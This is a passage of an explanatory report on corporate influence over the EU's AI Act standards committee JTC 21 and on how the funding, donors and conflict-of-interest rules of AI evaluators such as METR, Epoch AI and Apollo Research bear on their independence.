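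An industry majority also doesn't mean that the developers of the most capable models control the committee. More than half of the company representatives work for European firms, in fields including medical devices and telecoms, and most of those firms have only one representative. The search found four current employees of Microsoft, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, together about 5 per cent of the 143. IBM and Huawei had four each. If large technology companies dominate JTC 21, they must do so by some means other than their share of the seats.

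### Leading, drafting and voting

One likely explanation is that most members do little of the work. An official active in a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow what is going on and at most five write the standards. A company that can pay someone to attend every meeting may therefore have more influence than ten organisations whose volunteers attend twice a year.

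Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position that the national body has agreed, but still has influence. One member explained that a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts others to object, or ask for clarification at a convenient moment. Companies also gain visibility by hosting or sponsoring meetings. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin.

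Outsiders also hold important positions. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness.

Drafting may give companies more influence than chairing, because committees often start from someone else's text. Shrishak said that working groups begin with an open call for contributions, so companies with an internal policy can submit it and set the frame. International standards have the same effect on a larger scale. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled texts from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of the ISO and IEC texts,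 and six of them were corporate representatives.

The dispute over quality management shows the extent of this advantage. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and served as JTC 21's editor on quality management. An expert who sat on both committees said American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the international text. But ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the ISO definition would have allowed a company to weigh human rights against profit.

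The European Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for the Act's requirements on quality management, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line, keeping only what fitted. By the test for capture, the companies tried to steer the rule and largely failed, though the attempt delayed the work by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected companies of delaying on purpose to keep the work at ISO, but a real disagreement over a complicated text could have taken just as long.

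Multinationals have another advantage because votes depend on the national standards bodies. A multinational can join the body in every country where it has a branch, and try to persuade each one before the European committee meets. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, and then realising that they all had the same line manager.

Only a few national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. Industry holds more than half of the places in both France and Britain. Civil society holds 4 per cent of the places in France and two of 89 in Britain. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members are from industry. These lists are better evidence than a LinkedIn search because they come from the standards bodies, and they cover the committees where countries decide how to vote. They don't show how often a national committee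 adopted a position that its non-industry members opposed.

### What keeps outsiders away

Someone at a charity who wants to influence a standard must first join a national standards body, which often charges a membership fee. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, while some other participants had been writing standards for twenty years. To follow a subject back to its source, people must also take part in ISO and IEC, where the European associations have no automatic right to attend. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said this would mean doubling an association's resources.

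Confidentiality makes it harder to get outside help with the work. The same non-profit expert couldn't discuss who was on the committee. A small charity would normally ask a sympathetic academic to read a difficult draft, but under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. The charity therefore has to find the expertise among its own staff or persuade the academic to join too.

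EU law recognises four associations, representing small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and pays them to take part in standards work. The European Commission puts the average annual grants at €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer association ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These sums cover all European standards, not only those for AI. The Commission says the grants offset most of the associations' costs, but acknowledges that the associations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who know how standards work.

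None of the four associations has a vote. They can argue in the working groups, but if the national bodies disagree with them, they can only try to persuade some of those bodies to vote differently. ECOS mostly just monitors the AI work.

Taking part can still be worthwhile. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes how trade unions contributed to the standards on risk management and quality management, both of which will apply to AI used at work. When the two drafts went to an internal ballot in June 2025, ETUC convened its AI task force and sent the working group joint comments. The working group then held meetings to resolve the many comments it received.

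ETUC's comments reached the standards' writers while the text could still change. To judge their effect, a reader would have to compare them with the drafts from before and after. The civil society members whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believed their participation in the working groups was improving the protection of fundamental rights, although Dornier said they would know only after the votes.

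### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (complaint 2025/1974/MIK) on 26 September.

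Two court rulings gave the complaint more weight. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the development of harmonised standards in detail. In 2024 it ruled that these standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. The European Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with the case law.

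In its reply, the European Commission acknowledged that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but said it has no power to interfere in the technical content. It argued that a draft isn't part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling doesn't require anyone to release drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission added that it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each person.

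In an answer attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to efforts beyond their usual practice, including a website and an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, had also published a dashboard of the standards in progress in 2024, which he called highly unusual for such a committee. The dashboard shows outsiders what the committee is working on, but they still can't find out whose employees proposed a change or who opposed it.

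In her April 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and what it had done to include more people. She still considered the lack of access to minutes and membership lists an important problem, and noted that the court hadn't decided whether the public may see documents from the drafting stage. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to demand more openness.

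In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to ensure greater transparency from the organisations that write the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request doesn't bind the Commission, so campaigners gained official support but no right to see the documents.

### The decision to speed up drafting

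By late 2025, JTC 21 was well behind schedule. In October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". If a draft passed the public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

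A disability charity might read one of these drafts during the enquiry and notice that a test for bias leaves out disabled people. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee could correct the test before the formal vote, but under the faster one, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the flaw. If the Commission then accepted the standard, companies that followed it would benefit from the presumption of conformity while the charity waited for the next version to fix the test.

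The change also moves much of the work on six drafts from the working groups, where outsiders have been most effective, to a smaller group. Civil society experts have no vote, so their influence comes mainly from the working groups' discussions. Because the change favours experts who are already active, it also favours organisations that could afford to take part from the start. CEN-CENELEC replies that it consulted the recognised associations, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that the measure is temporary.

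The delay also hurt small companies, which need the standards more than large ones do because they have less money to work out their own way of complying. But CEN and CENELEC could have kept the small drafting group and still required it to answer serious objections before publication. They could also have reserved places in the group for the recognised associations and published the names of its members.

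### The code of practice and the Frontier Model Forum

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk systems, while general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under the code of practice. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU's AI Office invited national authorities and the providers of these models to help draft the code, and gave everyone else a supporting role. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions.

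The chairs of the process included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics, but no company staff. However, the model providers had their own workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without other participants present. If a provider said in one of these workshops that a proposed test was too expensive, a charity or a rival expert couldn't challenge the claim on the spot.

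Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the providers would do most of the work, but the process was unfinished then, and private workshops alone don't show that the chairs accepted what companies asked for. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver defended the code as a way to make developers, most of them from outside Europe, follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they are uniquely placed to address. Publishing a summary of each workshop, with the companies' main requests and the chairs' answers, would have taken little effort and let critics check their belief that the developers weakened the code.

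The Frontier Model Forum is further removed from public control. Its founders are all developers, and it represents their interests. It publishes guidance on subjects such as outside assessment. The EU's rules on balanced participation apply to recognised standards bodies but not to private associations, so a trade union that can claim a place in JTC 21 has no similar right to join the Forum.

The Forum's guidance doesn't create a presumption of conformity either, and companies in any industry may reasonably meet to compare their safety methods. Problems arise when a public body or formal committee adopts the result. ISO/IEC 42001 gave its supporters a head start in JTC 21, and the Forum's jailbreak scale could do the same for its members if a standards committee used it as a first draft. The committee could reduce that advantage by inviting competing drafts before choosing one and asking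 someone outside the Forum to edit the text.

### The case for private standards

Despite these problems, there is a serious argument for leaving standards to private bodies. The historians JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, whom Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, credit committees of engineers with producing useful standards much sooner than the market would have, at a time when governments were rarely willing to set any. The people who build a product know which tests are practical, and they can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who criticizes how the EU uses standards, agrees that laws would be even more complex if they had to include all the technical details.

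The argument is strongest when the people who write a standard suffer if it is bad. If a plug doesn't fit the socket, manufacturers lose sales and soon fix the design. When hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant, the harm falls on the applicant, and the software company and the employer may not notice. A private committee has much less reason to correct that mistake on its own, so it needs participants who will speak for the applicant.

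Private bodies aren't necessarily quick, either. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that a European standard takes six years on average. JTC 21's delays may be partly due to the unusual task of turning fundamental rights into technical requirements, which would be hard even for a committee with perfectly balanced membership.

### Ways to open the committees

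The Commission proposed new rules for European standards in October 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve them. According to The Brussels Times, the rules would give standards bodies stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and new requirements on transparency and accountability. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that national bodies would have to reduce what small firms pay to take part.

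Lower fees will help, but the largest cost is probably staff time. Giorgi says that gathering the unions' comments while attending the meetings is a full-time job. Public grants could pay for a named expert on each important standard, from the first draft to the last comment, including any related work at ISO. A pooled industry fund could do the same, though it would need safeguards against donors' influence. The recognised associations should also have a way to make their objections count. Giving them votes would change a system built on national membership. A more modest rule would require the committee to answer each formal objection from them in writing before the national bodies vote, and to send those answers to the Commission.

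**Balance rules.** Corporate Europe Observatory wants standards committees to follow rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws. The Commission objects that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to standards committees would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committees of expertise they need. This is a good reason not to copy that rule, but a committee can require its members to disclose their interests without excluding anyone.

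A company could easily get round a simple limit on company seats by hiring consultants or sending people through several countries. A better rule would count everyone who works for or is paid by the same corporate group as one interest, wherever they sit. It would also need to cover the national committees, since they decide the votes. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), an article sponsored by the association SMEunited, small firms warn that the proposed reform could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation, although standards also affect how well they can compete.

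**Open minutes and membership lists.** The European Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping minutes and membership lists private, and noted that anyone can see them by joining through a national body. Data protection is a weak reason to withhold the names of members' employers, since some national bodies already publish them. Copyright doesn't justify withholding them either, because a list of employers, unlike a draft standard, isn't something people might otherwise buy.

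Publishing full minutes is harder, because experts may speak less freely, or refuse to share technical information, if competitors can read every remark. CEN and CENELEC could instead publish only the decisions, the proposed changes and the organisations behind them. An outsider could then see whether seven national experts who supported an amendment all worked for the same company. Consultants would have to name the client they were working for, or the company could act through them without being named.

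The proposed rules would make harmonised standards available online for free. *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Gândul, puts their number at about 3,650 of roughly 27,000 European standards. A job applicant's lawyer could then read the standard that a software company claims to follow. But free access to a finished standard comes too late for readers to influence it. Standards bodies would also lose income from sales, and if they raised membership fees to compensate, the reform could shut out some of the people it is meant to help.

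The AI Act allows the European Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. Giorgi objects mainly to private organisations making decisions about fundamental rights, and this is the only remedy that takes the drafting away from them. In February 2026, the Commission said that it had no plans to use this power for AI, but that it might issue guidance while the standards were late and would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

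Industry would still have influence if the Commission wrote the specifications itself. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that senior officials' registered meetings on AI were already mostly with industry in 2023, and companies would have more reason to ask for meetings if officials were writing the specifications. The Commission would also need more technical staff. It used about a dozen officials to review JTC 21's drafts in 2025, and writing a standard takes much more work than reviewing one.

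The Commission could divide the task instead. After a public consultation, it could decide the questions that are mainly about rights, such as how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable in hiring software, and publish its reasons. JTC 21 could then write the test that measures the difference. Companies would still contribute where their expertise is most useful, and a citizen who thought the limit too generous would know that the Commission was responsible for it.

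## Who pays evaluators, and how to protect their findings from the payer

A safety standard does little good until someone competent checks whether a developer meets it. That person needs a salary and a lot of computing power, and most of the money in AI belongs to developers or their investors. A reader can't judge how far to trust an evaluation without knowing who supplies the evaluator's resources and who could withdraw them if the findings were unwelcome.

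### Tracing the money

Fees are the easiest tie to check, because American non-profits file an annual tax return that separates donations from payments for services. METR's 2024 return fits its claim to take no money from AI companies. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR earned nothing from services that year. It took in $13.6 million, 99.7 per cent of it from contributions and the rest from investments, and spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries.

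Free computing power is harder to trace because no money changes hands. Developers give METR free tokens, the units in which they meter model use, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Suppose an evaluator spends $8 million a year in cash and also uses tokens that would cost $4 million at list price. Developers then supply a third of its resources, although its accounts show no fees from them. If they stopped, the evaluator would have to raise another $4 million a year or cut its research. An evaluator could disclose this dependence by publishing the list-price value of what it receives from each company.

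Donors also need checking, since a company or its owners could give money as a donation. METR names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute, but doesn't say how much each gave. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that about $17 million for METR's work came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. This was part of about $38 million the initiative raised for Canary, a testing project involving METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's *Updates* adds that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

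METR has become stricter about donations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder Beth Barnes described an earlier policy that allowed some donations from AI developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the donations stayed below half of METR's funding. METR now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But the rule on its funding page doesn't mention investors, so as worded it would still allow a large donation from an outsider with a billion-dollar stake in Anthropic.

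Some donors to evaluators have financial stakes in AI companies. METR and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, both list support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main backer, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

Epoch AI publishes the sums it receives, so readers can also see how concentrated its funding is. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations since 2022 whose stated amounts total about $50 million. About 96 per cent of that came from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. Even if Epoch turned down every developer's money, it would still have reason to worry about losing that grantmaker's support.

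The evaluator and its staff may also own shares in developers. Epoch AI discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that some skilled evaluators may come from AI companies, and that these people usually can't sell their shares until a certain period has passed. It also warns about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

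Evaluators can also have social ties to AI companies, which don't appear in financial accounts. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

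### Evaluators with different paymasters

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging the companies Apollo evaluates. Apollo wants evaluation to become an established industry in which evaluators earn a fair market rate. It won't accept payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Nobody with a financial interest in a client may work on that client's evaluation.

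These rules prevent the crudest kinds of pressure, and an agreed fee for an agreed task is easier to examine than an open-ended grant. But evaluators who want repeat business are still under pressure, because a developer that dislikes a report can pay the full fee and hire someone else next year. Apollo's published rules don't limit the share of its income that may come from one client, so an outsider can't tell how much losing a client would hurt it.

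LMArena, which ranks models by asking users which answers they prefer, must satisfy both customers and shareholders. LMArena (2026) announced raising $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and annualised sales of these passed $30 million within four months of their launch. OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. By comparison, METR spent $8.2 million in 2024. Developers will probably pay more readily for evaluations that help them improve a product than for ones that might delay its release, so fees alone are unlikely to fund enough safety testing.

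In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four assessors to work inside the company. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Goodfire might want to please OpenAI, which chose it, but unusually it also has a part-owner, Anthropic, that could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI or from learning its secrets. OpenAI has good reason to guard against a leak, and it chose Goodfire after Anthropic had announced its investment. Readers of the eventual report have less protection, and would need to know how large Anthropic's stake is, whether it comes with votes or a board seat, and whether Anthropic can see Goodfire's work.

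| Evaluator | Who pays | Other ties to developers | Published safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, and the European AI Office for technical advice | Free tokens, social ties, a shared workplace | No money from AI companies or their employees |
| Apollo Research | Mainly the clients it works for | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power for one assessment | No outcome-based pay, no client grants or investments, recusal |
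| LMArena | AI companies, other businesses and investors | Developers use its results to improve their models | An open-source method |
| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic | OpenAI chose it as an assessor | Disclosure of the stake, if it follows AEF-1 |

### How much payment changes findings in other fields

Nobody has run a trial of how funding affects AI evaluations, but researchers have studied the problem in medicine and pollution control. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies with and without company funding. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every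 100 company-funded ones would.

The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Company-funded studies were no worse on most of them and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). A sponsor can influence the result before the study starts, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. It can also overstate a modest result, and the review found that conclusions matched results less closely in company-funded studies.

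An AI developer has similar opportunities. It can suggest the test tasks, choose the model version, or give the evaluator too little time to find the worst behaviour. An evaluator could then follow a flawless method and still miss the problem. But the Cochrane review compares studies that already differed in other ways. For instance, companies may pay for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. We therefore can't use the review's figures to work out how much of the gap the funding caused, or how large a gap to expect in AI.

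Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, went further and changed the payment system in a randomised trial. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. Working with the state regulator, the team followed 473 plants for two years. Some of the plants, selected at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the team changed four things:

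- It assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- It paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- It sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, it paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

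The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence than the Cochrane review because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. But the team introduced several changes together, so the trial can't show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. A reform that copies only the fund may achieve less than the full system did.

Some of these measures would carry over to AI better than others. Repeat checks would work well for tests of what a model can do, because a second team can rerun them if it gets the same version, tools and computing power. They are harder to apply to judgements about a company's culture or internal records. Random assignment is simpler with hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors than with a few developers and, in some specialities, two or three qualified evaluators. Gujarat's factories were also legally required to have audits,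 whereas an AI developer can usually decline an evaluation if it dislikes the evaluator it draws.

### FrontierMath: funding that contributors didn't know about

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, is a cautionary example of late disclosure. Epoch AI presented it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the problems and solutions. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

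In January 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was withholding some material from OpenAI so that it could check results independently.

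Because of the secrecy, mathematicians couldn't choose whether to write problems for OpenAI, and readers of the o3 score couldn't take into account that the company had access to most of the answers. Both objections hold whether or not OpenAI cheated, and there is no public evidence that it did.

Epoch's later testing suggests that OpenAI's funding didn't control Epoch's findings. In April 2025, Epoch reported that the released version of o3 scored about 10 per cent, well below the figure OpenAI had given in December. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since the model, the computing power and the set of problems had all changed, but Epoch still published a result that was awkward for the company that had paid for the test.

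Epoch AI now says it is committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements. When it decides whom to work with, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It lists OpenAI for the original FrontierMath benchmark and for two projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. But it gives the value only of large donations, not of company contracts, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore calculate how much Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving, but not on OpenAI.

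### What AEF-1 asks, and what its checklist misses

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is meant to make this kind of disclosure routine. Section 2.2 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. The specific points it lists include equity stakes, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor. The evaluator records its answers in a checklist that it can publish with its report.

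In November 2026, Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In December, he published a second essay arguing that the standard leaves large gaps.

**Recent jobs.** The word "simultaneously" excludes a job that ended last month. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. He describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. He says the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the recent job. Another researcher he describes consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for Transluce, although OpenAI had listed that researcher as a contributor to the model's safety documentation.

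He is right about the checklist. A reader who sees "No" beside the question about employment is likely to conclude that there is nothing to disclose, even though section 2.4 arguably covers any relevant conflict, including a recent job. The Forum could fix this by asking about employment over the past four years, which would take an evaluator a few minutes per person.

Barring former employees altogether would have much greater drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. But METR already has trouble finding enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and a four-year ban would exclude many of the people who know best how a developer works. A sensible compromise would be to disclose every recent job and keep people off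 evaluations of systems they helped build.

An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next month may have a stronger reason to be lenient than one who left it last year. The checklist question about current employment doesn't cover job talks or pending offers. METR's assessment of Anthropic contains an example, discussed below.

**Competitors' stakes.** Section 2.2 prohibits control by the company under evaluation but doesn't mention control by its competitors. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't prevent it from assessing OpenAI. The disclosure requirement makes this objection narrower than the one about jobs. Bak-Coleman prefers the approach of two American heart associations. When they write medical guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected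 recommendations. An evaluation team could similarly let a member with a conflict of interest run tests but not decide how serious the results are.

**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' holdings in AI companies. In his first essay, he asks how we would feel if oil companies' owners funded the charities behind an organisation that evaluated oil companies. He expects some to reply that billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Moving the shares removes the donors' personal profit, but if the charity keeps them, how much it can give away still depends on the AI company's success.

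The oil comparison is imperfect because many donors to AI evaluators give out of fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may welcome alarming results even if they own shares in AI developers. They could therefore push evaluators to exaggerate the risks of losing control of AI, or to neglect discrimination and other everyday harms. This is another reason for disclosure, since readers would want to know about a bias in either direction. An evaluator could ask each large donor to declare any substantial holdings in developers, and could publish the answers beside the donors' names.

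Some of Bak-Coleman's other complaints matter less. He points out that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical journal editors use one, and that about a third of its references are to its authors' own work, but neither fact weakens its rules. His point about relatives is more useful, because an evaluator could give his shares in a developer to his sister and answer every specific question in the checklist without mentioning the gift.

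He also argues that no disclosure form can remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access to a developer. That fear depends mostly on the evaluator's contract with the developer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of these objections because METR takes no fee and has unusually strict funding rules. Anthropic invited METR to examine how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

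METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain.

Some of METR's choices suggest independence. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's own estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published for an earlier model, because METR included data from unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

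An evaluator's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but it's hard to know which result would have suited the company best. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a finding that its research had doubled in speed might worry regulators but please investors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

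One of the evaluators was also discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman found this in the disclosures that METR published with the assessment, where the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed more than that question required, but readers had to look past a reassuring "No" to find the conflict.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, contains a better test than the checklist. Under it, staff should write down every detail of a possible conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. Most readers wouldn't mind if someone in talks about a job had only organised interview notes, but they probably would if that person had decided how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The simplest precaution is to move such a person off the evaluation as soon as the talks begin.

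Anthropic's right to redact non-public information was a larger problem, and one that even a team with no conflicts of interest would have faced. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

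That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from the public, but it doesn't explain why a second evaluator couldn't see it. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful in a system where someone else repeated some of their measurements. Anthropic could let another evaluator, with no ties to METR, redo a few of the main estimates from the unredacted data and publish only whether it agreed. Such a check would be more useful the more of a report the public has to take on trust.

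### Who should pay, choose and be able to stop paying

A developer can punish an unwelcome finding by choosing a different evaluator or withdrawing the money. Who makes these two decisions therefore matters at least as much as who pays, the question that proposals to protect evaluators often concentrate on.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money |
|---|---|---|---|
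| Fee from the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the developer, by inviting one | Donors |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Several developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | Any contributor, for its own share |
| Levy required by law | All developers above a threshold | The body that the law names | The legislature |
| Random assignment | Depends on the scheme | Chance, from a list of qualified evaluators | Depends on the scheme |
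| Limit on one client's share | The developer, up to the limit | The developer | The developer, but the loss is smaller |

**Philanthropy** lets an evaluator avoid taking a developer's money, and METR's finances show that donors can provide large sums quickly. But METR still needed an invitation from Anthropic to see the company's internal data. Philanthropy works best when an evaluator has many donors and could survive losing any one of them. By that measure, 20 medium-sized donors are safer than a single foundation that provides nearly all of the donations.

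**Pooled funds** have a long history in engineering. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a similar fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million.

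They would put an independent non-profit in charge, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. They want to avoid the conflict of interest of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

A pooled fund stops a developer from picking a friendly evaluator, but it doesn't necessarily free evaluators from developers as a group. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, could start the fund. If developers also appointed most of its board, evaluators would have to please the industry instead of a single company. And if contributions are voluntary, a company that receives a damaging report can stop paying. Evaluators would be better protected if outsiders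 held most of the board seats and companies committed their money several years in advance.

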